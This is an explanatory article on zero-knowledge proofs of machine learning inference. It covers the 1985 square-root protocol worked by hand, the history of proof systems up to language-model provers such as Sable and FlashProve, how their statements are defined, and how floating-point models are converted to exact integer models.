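# Zero-knowledge proofs of machine learning inference: completeness, soundness and cost

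## The 1985 protocol and how proofs reached neural networks

A zero-knowledge proof of machine learning inference is cryptographic evidence that a given output came from running one fixed model on a given input. Whoever runs the model makes the proof, and anyone else can check it without seeing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model computes. The general idea comes from *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985), which showed that some statements can be proved while revealing essentially nothing beyond the fact that they are true. Researchers applied related methods to small neural networks in 2017 and, by 2026, to language models with tens or hundreds of billions of weights.

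A client who sends a prompt to a hosted language model gets back only text. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), which describes a proof system of the same name from the company MoonMath.ai, lists what the client cannot tell from that text: which model wrote it, whether the host compressed the weights more than it advertised, whether it cut the answer short, and whether it chose the words with the randomness it had promised. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) adds other ways for a host to save money, such as skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the earlier part of a long conversation, or returning a stored answer to a similar request. If a host does these things only occasionally, a client cannot detect them from the text. The model's developer is not necessarily responsible. *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), in which the AI company Anthropic announced a proof system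 called FlashProve, also mentions routing services that secretly substitute another model to cut costs, and attackers who tamper with the reply on its way to the client.

Other kinds of evidence have limitations. Trusted hardware can attest to the software that ran, but Song points out that the client then has to trust the chip vendor's keys and firmware. A signed receipt comes from the same party the client is trying to check. A second party could rerun the request or compare statistical fingerprints of the computation, but only if it has the weights, which the client of a closed model does not. Solberg argues for a cryptographic proof because its guarantee rests only on cryptographic assumptions and anyone can check it at any later time without the weights.

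The prover, usually the model's host, makes the proof, and the verifier checks it. The simplest finite fields are the integers modulo a prime p, where sums and products wrap around at p and you can divide by any element except zero. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same output. A commitment is a short value that fixes some data, such as a model's weights, so that the prover cannot change the data later. The hash of a file is a crude example.

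A zero-knowledge proof has three properties. Completeness means that an honest prover with a true statement convinces the verifier. Soundness means that no cheating prover can get a false statement accepted, except with a small probability called the soundness error. Zero-knowledge means that the verifier learns nothing beyond the truth of the statement. It is not obvious that a proof can have all three, since people usually prove they have something by showing it. A protocol small enough to do by hand shows how.

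### A proof about a square root

Arithmetic modulo a whole number N keeps only the remainder after division by N. A number x is a quadratic residue modulo N if it is the square of some w, meaning that w² and x leave the same remainder. All the numbers here share no factor with N, so division works even though N is not prime. When N is the product of two large secret primes, finding w from x is as hard as factoring N. Even deciding whether such a w exists appears to be hard. When Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff published the journal version of their paper, *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, in 1989, the best method they knew was to factor N first.

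Let N = 77 and let the prover's secret be w = 10. Its square is 100, which leaves 23, so the public number is x = 23. (With N this small the secret is safe from nobody, because anyone can try every candidate in a minute or two. The steps are the same for a number of six hundred digits.) The prover wants to convince the verifier that 23 is a square modulo 77. Sending 10 would settle the matter and would also give the secret away. Instead the two parties go through this round:

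1. The prover picks a fresh random number r, here 5, and sends its square, a = r² = 25.
2. The verifier flips a coin and sends the result as a challenge, 0 or 1.
3. On challenge 0 the prover replies with z = r. On challenge 1 the prover replies with z = r·w modulo N.
4. The verifier squares the reply. On challenge 0 the result must equal a; on challenge 1 it must equal a·x modulo N.

Suppose the coin gives 1. The prover replies with z = 5·10 = 50. The verifier computes 50² = 2500 = 32·77 + 36 and 25·23 = 575 = 7·77 + 36. Both equal 36 modulo 77, so the verifier accepts. If the coin had given 0, the reply would have been 5, and both sides would have been 25.

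The protocol has perfect completeness. An honest prover always passes, whatever r and the coin turn out to be, because (r·w)² = r²·w² = a·x.

Now suppose a cheat claims that 6 is a square modulo 77, which is false. The cheat can prepare for either challenge, but not both. To prepare for challenge 0, the cheat can send a square such as 25. Challenge 1 then requires a square root of 25·6 = 150, which is 73 modulo 77, and 73 has no square root modulo 77. To prepare for challenge 1, the cheat can choose the reply first, say z = 50, and work back to a = z²/x = 36/6 = 6. This passes challenge 1, since 6·6 = 36, but challenge 0 requires a square root of 6, which does not exist modulo 77.

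When x is not a square, no choice of a lets a cheating prover answer both challenges. If it had valid replies z₀ and z₁ for the same a, then z₀² = a and z₁² = a·x, so (z₁/z₀)² = x, which would make x a square. The prover must send a before the verifier flips the coin, so a false statement survives one round with probability at most 1/2. Over k rounds, each with a fresh coin, the probability is at most 2⁻ᵏ, which is below one in a million after twenty rounds. Goldwasser and colleagues run as many rounds as N has binary digits, which is seven for N = 77 and far more than necessary for numbers of realistic size. The bound holds however much computing power the prover has, because no search can find a square root that doesn't exist.

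The same division would expose the secret of an honest prover who reused r. If the prover used r = 5 in two rounds and the coin fell differently each time, the verifier would hold the replies 5 and 50 and could divide 50 by 5 to get the secret, 10. The prover therefore picks a fresh r in every round. The calculation also shows that anyone who can answer both challenges could work out a square root, which is a stronger claim than that a square root exists. Later proof systems use arguments of this kind to show that a prover has the private data behind a statement, such as a set of weights.

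Zero-knowledge is harder to define, because it is a claim about what someone has not learned. In 1985, Goldwasser and colleagues gave the example of a reporter deciding whether to phone a police officer about a crime. If the reporter could have typed out the same conversations at home, with the same probabilities, the reporter would gain no knowledge from the call. The reporter at the typewriter corresponds to a simulator, a program that knows the public statement but not the secret and produces transcripts like those of the real protocol.

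For the square root protocol, the simulator works backwards. It picks the challenge first, then a random reply, and then computes an a that fits both. If it picks challenge 1 and reply 50, it squares 50 modulo 77 to get 36 and divides by 23. Dividing by 23 modulo 77 is the same as multiplying by 67, since 23·67 = 1541 = 20·77 + 1, and 36·67 = 2412 leaves the remainder 25. The simulated transcript is therefore a = 25, challenge 1, reply 50. This is identical to the earlier honest round, but the simulator computed it without using the secret square root, 10.

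One matching transcript would prove little, so the simulator must also produce each transcript as often as the real protocol does. Sixty positive integers below 77 share no factor with it other than 1. With two possible challenges, there are 120 possible transcripts, and both the real protocol and the simulator produce each with probability 1/120. A verifier who flips the coin honestly therefore gains nothing it could not have generated alone.

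A dishonest verifier might choose its challenge based on a instead of flipping a coin. The simulator can handle this too. It guesses the challenge, computes a, runs the dishonest verifier's program on a, and restarts the round if the guess was wrong. Since a is a random square whichever challenge the simulator guessed, the verifier's challenge is independent of the guess. The guess is therefore right half the time, and a round takes two attempts on average.

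A simulator can produce a convincing transcript without the secret because it knows the challenge before it has to fix the value a. A cheating prover facing a live verifier must fix a first, which is why the live exchange convinces the verifier. A recording of the exchange doesn't convince a third party, who can't tell whether a or the challenge came first.

### What the 1985 paper contains

The protocol above does not appear in the 1985 conference paper, although the work is usually dated to that year. The paper instead gives a protocol for the opposite statement, that x is *not* a square modulo N. This choice makes sense because a number can be proved square by showing a square root, whereas the only ordinary proof known for a non-square required revealing the factors of N.

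In the 1985 protocol, the verifier picks a random r and secretly flips a coin to decide whether to send r² or x·r², and the prover has to say which one it received. The prover must be able to recognise squares modulo N, for example because it knows the factors of N. With N = 77, x = 6 and r = 5, the verifier sends 25 or 73. Only 25 is a square modulo 77, so the prover can tell them apart. With x = 23, the verifier would send 25 or 36, which are both squares, so a cheating prover would have to guess.

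This protocol leaks information, because a dishonest verifier could send a number of its own choosing and learn from the answer whether it is a square, which the verifier may have been unable to work out alone. Goldwasser and colleagues prevented this by making the verifier first show that it knows how it constructed the number. To check this, the prover picks a random half of a shuffled list of numbers, and the verifier explains how it made them. The 1985 paper mentions a proof of possessing a square root only in passing, while discussing another protocol, and does not give the steps.

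The steps appear in the journal version, which Goldwasser and colleagues published in 1989. It includes the protocol for squares and a simpler form of the one for non-squares that they credit to Cohen. The journal received the first manuscript in August 1985 and accepted a revision in April 1988, so the printed dates do not settle when the three found the protocol for squares. The idea of a proof as a conversation with a small chance of error, and a way to measure how much knowledge the conversation gives away, certainly date from 1985 and are the larger part of the achievement.

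### From square roots to language models

The 1985 protocol dealt only with statements about squares. In 1986 Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity*, showed that every statement in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. NP is the class of statements whose truth a computer can check quickly given a suitable witness, the private data that makes the statement true. The claim that a model returns a certain reply is such a statement, because anyone with the weights can check it by running the model. Zero-knowledge proofs of neural network inference have therefore been possible in principle since 1986, but the construction was impractical for networks of any interesting size. It turns the statement into a graph-colouring problem, and the verifier inspects one edge in each round. A cheating prover whose colouring is wrong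 at only one edge will usually escape detection in a given round, so the number of rounds has to grow with the graph.

Also in 1986, Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir removed the need for the prover and verifier to interact. A host cannot go through a long series of random challenges with every client, and a client may want to pass the proof on to somebody else. Their transform replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes of the messages so far. In the square root protocol, the prover would choose k random numbers, square them, and hash N, x and the k squares together. The first k bits of the output serve as the challenges. The prover publishes the squares along with its replies to the challenges, and anyone can recompute the hash and check every round.

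This works because the hash preserves the order of events. The challenges do not exist until the prover has fixed all the squares, and changing any square scrambles the challenges for the others. However, a cheating prover can now try in private as often as they like and publish only the attempt that works, whereas a live verifier would see every failure. Each attempt succeeds with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so about 2ᵏ attempts are enough. Twenty rounds, a reasonable number in an interactive protocol, can therefore be defeated with about a million hash computations, which a laptop finishes in moments. For this reason, designers aim for a far smaller soundness error than an interactive protocol would need. They must also assume that the hash function behaves like a truly random function, an idealisation called the random-oracle model.

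Around 1990, Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised sumcheck, a protocol that reduces a claim about a large sum to a claim about one random point. Its challenges are elements of a finite field instead of coin flips, so in a large field a cheating prover has only a tiny chance of passing a single run. In 1992, Joe Kilian showed how to make a proof much shorter than the witness, which matters for a model whose weights fill tens of gigabytes. The prover commits to a long proof by hashing it, and the verifier checks only a few randomly chosen places. Soundness then holds only against provers without the computing power to break the hash function, and cryptographers call such a proof an argument. In 1994, Silvio Micali applied the Fiat–Shamir transform to Kilian's construction and obtained a short argument in a single message. A short, non-interactive argument that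 the prover knows a witness is now called a SNARK, and a zkSNARK is also zero-knowledge.

This work did not account for the prover's workload. The 1985 definition gives the prover unlimited computing power, which no host has. In 2008 Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum published the protocol now known as GKR, after their initials. It uses sumcheck to work through a computation layer by layer. The prover's workload is feasible, and the verifier does much less work than it would take to repeat the computation. Neural networks are also built in layers, and much of the later work on proofs for them descends from GKR.

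General-purpose SNARKs became usable from about 2013. Pinocchio, by Bryan Parno and colleagues, translated ordinary programs into equations over a finite field and produced proofs of a few hundred bytes. It first needed a setup phase whose secret randomness somebody had to destroy. STARKs, which Eli Ben-Sasson and colleagues introduced in 2018, rely on hash functions and need no secret setup, but their proofs are longer. Sable and FlashProve both commit to their data with hashes, as STARKs do.

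Proofs reached neural networks in 2017 with SafetyNets, by Zahra Ghodsi, Tianyu Gu and Siddharth Garg. It used sumcheck to let a client verify a small network that an untrusted cloud service had run. The network's activation functions had to be squares, which are easy to express in field arithmetic. The client knew the weights, so the proof did not need to hide them. In 2021 zkCNN, by Tianyi Liu, Xiang Xie and Yupeng Zhang, added zero-knowledge and an efficient sumcheck for convolutions, the main operation in image-recognition networks. Other groups used general-purpose proof systems. Solberg cites ZKML and ezkl, two tools that compile a model into the equations of an existing SNARK.

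Inference is harder to prove for language models, partly because of their size and partly because they use functions such as softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities and can't be written using only additions and multiplications. In 2024, zkLLM, by Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang, handled models with up to 13 billion weights. It used sumcheck for the matrix multiplications and a lookup argument (a proof that every value in a list appears in a fixed table) for the other operations.

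Solberg names three obstacles that remained to applying that result to the models that hosts actually serve. A proof needs an exact function, but models normally run in floating-point arithmetic, whose results change with the software and the number of requests in a batch. Fast provers calculate in small fields, where an equation can hold modulo p but fail over the ordinary integers. The full record of a long run through a large model does not fit on the graphics processor or in the machine's main memory.

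Two systems from November 2026 work at this scale. Anthropic's FlashProve proves inference of Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion weights and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. FlashProve is a zkSNARK, so its proofs hide the weights. Solberg's Sable proves inference of Qwen2.5-32B, whose 32 billion weights are public. Although Sable is related to the work above, it is not zero-knowledge, because each proof reveals some values computed from the run, and enough proofs would reveal the weights of a closed model. Solberg therefore offers it for open models and for auditors. Hiding the weights would require an additional layer that is not yet complete.

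Both systems prove an integer model, an exact integer function that replaces the floating-point one. In FlashProve-Next, which is an independent researcher's work despite its name, Song objects that hosts don't run the integer model, and that the two models diverge on long texts and wherever two candidate words are nearly tied, so an honest host may be unable to produce a proof. FlashProve-Next therefore leaves the floating-point model unchanged and proves a random sample of its steps, each to within a rounding tolerance. This guarantee is looser, and at the default settings a host could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Song has so far run the whole-model prover only on models of 0.6 and 4 billion weights, and the zero-knowledge argument for the newest version is still open. Solberg instead requires the host to serve the integer model itself, which makes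 the proof exact but leaves open how good the integer model is.

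## Stating what the proof claims

The square root protocol proved one short claim, that 23 is a square modulo 77. A claim about a language model's reply has more parts: the weights, the prompt, the reply, the rule for choosing each word and the randomness behind that choice. If the claim leaves one of these out, a dishonest host can choose it freely and still produce a valid proof.

Cryptographers write the claim a proof makes as a relation, a set of pairs, each made of a public statement and a private witness. A statement is true if some witness pairs with it. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple version for inference. The statement is an input x and an output y, the witness is the weights W, and the pair is in the relation when f(W, x) − y = 0, where f is the model.

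Taken literally, this version is almost trivially true, because for any input x and output y there are weights that map x to y, such as those of a network that ignores its input and always returns y. A host could therefore produce a valid proof for any reply. To prevent this, the statement has to fix the weights in advance, which it does through the commitment.

### Sable's statement

Solberg defines a statement with five public fields:

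- C, the commitment to the weights.
- The decoding policy, which consists of a temperature (how random the choice of words is), a maximum reply length and a list of stop tokens. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes, and a stop token marks the end of a reply.
- x, the prompt, as a sequence of P tokens.
- y, the reply, as a sequence of G tokens.
- n, a nonce, which is a 256-bit number that the client picks for this request.

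The witness is W. A hash of n, C, x and the policy gives the seed r, from which the model takes all its randomness. The statement and the witness belong to the relation when three conditions hold:

1. C is a commitment to W.
2. Every token of y is the one that F, the integer model, chooses with weights W and seed r after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens of the reply.
3. No token before the last is a stop token, and the last one either is a stop token or brings the reply to its maximum length.

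The first two conditions amount to y = F(W, x, r) for the committed weights. Without the third, the first 50 tokens of a valid 500-token reply would also be a valid reply, so a host could stop early and save most of the work. The client still has to check that the policy's maximum length is the one it requested, because a host that could set the limit to 50 could stop there.

The nonce matters when the temperature is above zero. Sable then gives each candidate token a whole-number weight and uses a number u between 0 and 2³⁰ − 1 to choose among them. It gets u by hashing the seed with the token's position, so the same seed always selects the same token. Suppose only three candidates have nonzero weights, 5, 3 and 2. Sable multiplies u by the total weight, 10, divides by 2³⁰ and rounds down, which gives a number from 0 to 9. Results from 0 to 4 select the first candidate, 5 to 7 the second,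 and 8 or 9 the third.

A host that chose its own seed could generate a thousand replies, keep the one it liked best and prove that the model produced it. Including the client's nonce in the hash limits the host to one seed per request. The host could still refuse to answer until a nonce gives a reply it likes, so Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or send the nonce only once the host is bound to answer. FlashProve-Next also uses a nonce from the host, and Song states that the guarantee does not cover a host that retries its own nonce. At temperature zero the nonce has no effect, because the model always picks the highest-scoring token (greedy choice).

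Hosts often put their own system prompt before the client's text, and the prompt field exposes these hidden instructions. In Sable, the client tokenizes its own text and must receive the full token sequence, including anything the host added. If the host ran the model on a longer sequence than it disclosed, its proof is about a different x and the client rejects it.

A statement that let the host keep an arbitrary prefix private would be nearly worthless. The host could generate a reply with a smaller model, use the prefix to instruct the large model to repeat it word for word, and usually get a valid proof that the large model wrote it.

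Many companies want to keep their system prompts secret. Song's relation allows this by having the host commit to the hidden prompts and templates together with the weights. The hidden text becomes part of the witness, but the host can't choose new text for each reply. The host must also assemble the token sequence by fixed rules, which prevent it from adding extra control tokens. The client never sees the hidden text but learns that it matches the published commitment.

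### Proving a whole reply in one pass

A model generates a reply one token at a time, using the earlier tokens to compute each new one. The prover doesn't have to repeat this process, because it starts with the whole reply.

Suppose a prompt has four tokens, A B C D, and the reply has three, E F G. During generation, the model processes A B C D and generates E, then processes E and generates F, then processes F and generates G. The prover instead runs the model once on A B C D E F. In the models that Sable covers, the output at each position depends only on that position and earlier ones, so the scores at D, E and F are the same as when the model generated E, F and G. The proof has to show that the scores at D lead to E, those at E to F and those at F to G. If the host had replaced F with another token, the check at E would fail.

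The pass covers P + G − 1 positions, because the last token of the reply is never an input to the model. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens and a reply of 500, that is 1,499 positions. A prover that treated each new token as a separate run from the beginning would cover 624,750. Using a single pass requires F to give exactly the same scores that way as token by token, which is one reason for using an integer model.

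### The formal definitions

Peng and colleagues describe a proof system as three algorithms. The first generates public parameters for a given computation. Prove takes a statement s and a witness W and returns a proof. Verify takes s and the proof, but not W, and returns 1 to accept or 0 to reject. The standard definitions for the inference relation R are as follows.

- **Completeness.** For every pair (s, W) in R, Verify(s, Prove(s, W)) = 1 with probability 1.
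- **Soundness.** If no W pairs with s in R, then any efficient prover gets Verify to accept s with probability at most ε, the soundness error.
- **Knowledge soundness.** There is an efficient program, the extractor, that can run a prover repeatedly and see its hash computations. If the prover gets Verify to accept s with probability δ, the extractor outputs a W with (s, W) in R with probability at least δ − κ, where κ is a small knowledge error.
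- **Zero-knowledge.** There is an efficient simulator that receives s but not W. For every (s, W) in R, no efficient program can tell the simulator's output from Prove(s, W) with more than a negligible advantage. In the random-oracle model, the simulator may also choose some of the hash function's outputs.

Completeness covers only true statements, so it doesn't guarantee that a client will get a proof. Sable's F is undefined on inputs that push an intermediate value out of its permitted range, so an honest host has no true statement to prove for those inputs and must refuse. Song's target for the whole service is that an honest host should fail to produce a proof for at most one response in about a million, even if someone writes prompts designed to make it fail.

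Ordinary soundness is weaker than it seems when the statement contains a hash. Sable's commitment is 256 bits long, while the weights of a 32-billion-weight model fill tens of gigabytes. A huge number of weight sets therefore share the same commitment, although nobody can feasibly find two of them. Some of those sets almost certainly produce whatever reply a dishonest host wants, and their existence alone makes the statement true.

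Knowledge soundness deals with this problem because it requires the host to have the weights it used. The extractor corresponds to the division that recovered the secret 10 in the square root protocol. If the extracted weights differed from those the publisher committed to, the two sets together would break the hash function. Solberg proves ordinary soundness for Sable and argues separately that opening the commitment in two different ways would require a hash collision. Song requires knowledge soundness because the statement in FlashProve-Next is that the host *holds* a record of a valid computation.

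These systems are called arguments because their definitions of soundness and knowledge soundness consider only efficient cheating hosts. Their short proofs rely on hashes, which a host with unlimited computing power could defeat, so Solberg's bound for Sable depends on how much computation the host does. A cheating host that computes the transcript hash Q times succeeds with probability at most about Q · 2⁻¹⁰³, plus a much smaller term for collisions. With 2⁶⁴ hash computations the bound is about one in 550 billion, and with 2¹⁰³ it reaches about 1 and no longer gives any guarantee.

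Zero-knowledge hides only what the statement leaves out. The prompt and the reply are public to the verifier, so a client can still train an imitation of the model on the replies. Song's simulator receives the request, the visible reply, the usage counts the service already reports, the commitment and some public information about the service, such as upper limits on size. Everything else must stay hidden, including the number of layers and any reasoning the model does before it answers.

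If a hidden value in the computation sometimes prevents the host from producing a proof, each failure leaks information about that value. Song shows that if such failures occur at any rate above zero, an attacker can eventually distinguish the real system from the simulator.

### A valid proof of the wrong statement

Even a sound proof can mislead if nobody checks which statement it proves. In *Proof Validity Is Not Statement Validity*, Espejel gives the example of a model that inspects photographs of turbine blades. A proof might correctly show that a network ran and returned "worn", while the maintenance record lists that result under the wrong aircraft, or attributes it to an approved model when an older one produced it.

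Espejel tested this with a verifier in the style of ezkl. Espejel started from a valid proof and changed seven things one at a time: the labels for the model, the input, the output and the numerical settings, the hash of the model file, the context the proof was meant for, and the public values inside the proof. A program that checked only the proof rejected only the change to the public values, while a program that also compared all the labels with a commitment to the full claim rejected all seven changes.

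The perfect score is unsurprising, since the second program was built to check exactly those labels. Seven changes to one proof are also weak evidence of how often real products make this mistake. The test does show that the mistake occurs outside ezkl, since Espejel found no flaw in ezkl and it had correctly checked what it was given.

Sable guards against relabelling by hashing the statement before anything else in the proof. Changing the prompt or the policy afterwards changes every later challenge, so the proof fails. The client must still supply the right statement, which means comparing x with the prompt it sent, the policy with the one it requested, and C with a value from a source it trusts.

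### Who publishes the commitment

In Solberg's design, that source is a registry, which publishes C when the model is released. The registry also publishes a second hash, which covers every constant outside the weights, such as the rounding rules and lookup tables. The client must not get either value from the host. A host that supplied the second hash could change the model's behaviour without changing its weights, for instance by altering the softmax table.

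For an open model such as Qwen2.5-32B, users barely have to trust the registry, because anyone can download the weights, run the published conversion program and recompute both hashes.

Nobody outside the company can do this for a closed model. Razzaq (2026) explains in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* that, with FlashProve, the provider publishes the commitment itself before it serves any requests. How much that helps depends on whom the client suspects. If the client suspects a dishonest routing service, a commitment from the model's developer is enough, because the router can't prove another model's replies against it.

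If the client suspects the developer, the commitment proves only consistency. As long as every client checks the same published value, the developer can't switch to a smaller model at busy times and still prove its replies. But it could have committed to the smaller model from the start and sold it under the larger one's name, and every proof would still be valid. Sable has a further gap because its soundness theorem assumes that the committed weights lie between −127 and 127. For closed models, Solberg proposes a one-time proof that the weights are in this range but has not built it.

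An outside party can connect a closed commitment to something the client cares about. For example, an auditor with access to the weights could recompute the commitment. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto et al., 2024) proposes proving a model's outputs on a whole test dataset and packaging the proofs as an attestation of the model's score. If the attestation and later inference proofs use the same commitment, a client learns that the model answering its question earned that score.

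### What the relation leaves out

The relation does not require the model's replies to be true. If the committed model gives the wrong date for a battle, the host can prove that reply as easily as a correct one. The same applies to documents and search results that the host adds to the conversation. Solberg treats them as part of the prompt only if the client can check where they came from, and Song excludes the truth of outside tools' outputs from what is proved.

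The relation also contains no condition about safety, so a model with a hidden flaw from training still computes F correctly. Peng and colleagues treat training and testing as separate statements to prove. Even an attested safety score covers only the prompts in the test.

A proof also doesn't identify the machine that did the work. Song describes the claim as possession of a valid record of the computation, whichever processor produced it. Razzaq lists confirming that particular hardware is running inference as one use of FlashProve for regulators, but they would need other evidence to connect the proof to the hardware. Another listed use, making sure that a host serves only approved models, would require a proof for every reply, because each proof covers only one reply.

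### What Sable and FlashProve each certify

According to Anthropic, provable inference aims to show that each response came from the committed model. FlashProve's default setting certifies less. Solberg, who developed the competing system, compares the two as follows.

| | Sable | FlashProve, default setting |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens checked | Every token of the reply | One, the greedy choice after the window |
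| Longest sequence | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Random sampling | Checked against the client's nonce | Not checked |
| Reply cut short | Rejected | Passes as a shorter reply |
| Weights hidden from the verifier | No | Yes |

A default FlashProve proof shows that the committed model, after reading a window of up to 1,024 tokens, would choose a particular next token. It doesn't show that the model wrote the text in the window. Certifying a 300-token reply this way would take 300 proofs, one per token. FlashProve also has an optional setting that checks every token of a stored reply, but against a looser standard than greedy choice.

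The difference affects how to read FlashProve's speed. Razzaq reports about 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 requests, with each batch taking about 221 seconds. Twenty-four windows of 1,024 tokens make 24,576 tokens, and dividing by 221 seconds gives about 111 per second, so the figure includes every token the model processes. At the default setting, the same batch certifies 24 generated tokens.

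Checking a single token is also a weak test for substitution, because different models often produce the same next token. If a cheaper model greedily picks the same token as the committed model at 80% of positions, a check at one random position would miss the substitution 80% of the time, and ten independent checks would miss it about 11% of the time. Sable's statement covers the whole reply, so it is false if even one token differs.

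## Replacing floating-point arithmetic with exact integers

If one wrong token makes the statement false, an honest host can also fail to prove it. Suppose a host runs the right model on the right prompt, but rounding makes one token differ from the one the proof system computes. The statement is then false, and no proof of it exists. With ordinary floating-point arithmetic this would happen often, so the proof system would not be complete.

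### Why the same prompt gives different replies

A floating-point number keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and the hardware rounds away the rest after each operation. The order of additions can therefore change a sum. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because 1004 rounds to 1000 both times. Adding the fours first gives 1000 + 8 = 1008, which rounds to 1010.

A client's reply can depend on how many other people are using the service. The server processes requests together in batches, whose size depends on how busy it is, and GPU programs (kernels) split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. People often blame the unpredictable order in which the GPU's parallel threads finish, but *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, showed that this is mostly wrong, since multiplying the same two matrices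 a thousand times on a GPU gives identical results.

Thinking Machines asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 replies gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave "New York City". Replies keep diverging after a split like this because the model generates each token from the ones before it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found similar effects from changing the number or version of the GPUs, especially in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought and a different answer.

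A host can avoid this by using kernels that add in the same order whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 Feynman replies were identical. A test workload on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, though Thinking Machines had not put much effort into optimising the kernels. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) reports a smaller overhead for training, between 1.6% and 8.2% on a model of 7 billion weights.

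Fixed kernels make inference repeatable on one kind of machine, but a proof would still have to reproduce every floating-point rounding using only arithmetic in a finite field. Most systems instead replace the model with a version that uses integers.

### Building the integer model

Solberg's conversion program starts from the published weights of Qwen2.5-32B, which are in BF16, a 16-bit floating-point format. It first deals with outliers, the few activations (intermediate values the model computes from a prompt) that are much larger than the rest. A format with few bits can cover their range only by representing the other values with little precision. The program applies a fixed random rotation that spreads the large values over many positions. In exact arithmetic, the rotation would not change the model's output.

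The integer model then uses these formats:

- **Weights** are whole numbers from −127 to 127. Each column of a weight matrix has its own scale, which is a power of two.
- **Activations passed from layer to layer** are 24-bit whole numbers, in units of 1/1,024. The number 1.5 becomes 1,536.
- **Inputs to a matrix multiplication** are again whole numbers from −127 to 127. Sable scales down each row of activations by the smallest power of two that makes the whole row fit.

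Every scale is a power of two, so changing scale only means dividing by a power of two and rounding. In these steps, Sable rounds to the nearest whole number, with ties going up, so 2.5 becomes 3 and −2.5 becomes −2. Another rule would have worked as well, as long as the host and the proof both used it.

For example, the dot product of the activations (1.5, −0.72, 0.33) and the weights (0.30, 0.25, −0.41) is exactly 0.45 − 0.18 − 0.1353 = 0.1347.

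1. In units of 1/1,024, the activations are 1536, −737 and 338.
2. Dividing by 8 would leave 192, which is too large, so Sable divides by 16. After rounding, the activations are 96, −46 and 21, in units of 1/64.
3. The conversion program has already turned the weights into 77, 64 and −105, in units of 1/256.
4. The sum of the products is 7392 − 2944 − 2205 = 2243, in units of 1/16,384.
5. Dividing by 16 returns to units of 1/1,024. The result is 140.1875, which rounds to 140.

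The answer is 140/1,024, or about 0.1367. It is 1.5% too high, mainly because of the rounding to 8 bits in steps 2 and 3. Step 4 involves no rounding because all the activations in the row share one scale and all the weights in the column share another. The products can therefore be added in any order and in any batch. Sable's sums in these layers have at most 32,768 products of at most 127² each, so they stay below 2²⁹ and can't wrap around the prime, which is about 2³¹.

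Softmax needs exponentials, which Sable reads from a table. Attention gives each earlier token a score, and the table turns the gap between that score and the highest one into a whole number from 0 to 1,024. The top-scoring token gets 1,024, and any token that deserves less than 1/2,048 of that gets 0. Each entry is the whole number nearest to the true value. Where the true value lies very close to a rounding boundary, Solberg recomputed it to 60 digits so that every machine would produce the same table. (The prover must also show that it read the table correctly, which takes a lookup argument.)

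Tables can be very inaccurate when their inputs cover a wide range. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (Yoon, Zhang and Liao, 2026) studied proof-friendly number formats in nine language models. Each layer of these models divides its activations by their root mean square (RMSNorm), which requires an inverse square root. The study tried computing the inverse square root with an ordinary table of 65,536 evenly spaced entries. At one place in Qwen2.5-7B, the inputs ran from 0 to about 65,461, so neighbouring entries were almost 1 apart and 66% of the inputs used the entry for zero. With tables of this size, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose about 1,500-fold. Using tables with 2²⁴ entries for the inverse square root alone reversed the increase.

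Sable avoids the larger table with a form of scientific notation. It writes the sum of squares as a power of four times a number between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁶, and looks up only that number. Small and large inputs then get about the same relative precision.

The conversion takes less than four minutes on one GPU. The conversion program itself uses floating-point arithmetic, so repeating it on different hardware may, in rare ties, produce a weight that differs by one. Changing a single weight changes the commitment, so an honest recomputation can fail to match the registry's value. Two runs on the same setup gave identical models.

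### How much accuracy the model loses

Solberg compared the integer model with the BF16 original and with two 8-bit versions of the kind that hosts already use. One uses FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, and the other, SmoothQuant INT8, uses 8-bit integers for matrix multiplications but leaves the rest of the model in floating point. The perplexity test covered 296,815 predictions on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam with 14,042 questions, and GSM8K contains 1,319 school mathematics problems.

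| Version of Qwen2.5-32B | Perplexity | Same greedy token as BF16 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 5.151 | – | 83.2% | 88.6% |
| FP8 | 5.186 (+0.7%) | 95.5% | 83.0% | 88.4% |
| SmoothQuant INT8 | 5.231 (+1.6%) | 93.9% | 83.2% | 88.2% |
| Sable's integer model | 5.580 (+8.3%) | 86.3% | 81.8% | 88.0% |

The integer model is worse than both of the usual 8-bit versions. The 8.3% rise in perplexity is well established (95% interval 7.3% to 9.5%), but the GSM8K difference is only about eight problems and could easily be chance. The greedy token changed at 13.7% of positions, though most of these changes are not new mistakes. BF16 predicted the article's actual next token 62.0% of the time and the integer model 60.4%, so at many of the changed positions neither model was right, or each was right about equally often.

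To find the cause of the perplexity gap, Solberg made one step at a time more precise. Using 12 bits instead of 8 for queries and keys, the vectors that determine attention scores, removed 37% of the gap. A floating-point softmax did not help. Most of the remaining loss is unexplained, though the 8-bit inputs to the other multiplications are likely causes. None of these more precise versions can be proved as it stands, and wider queries and keys would make proving slower.

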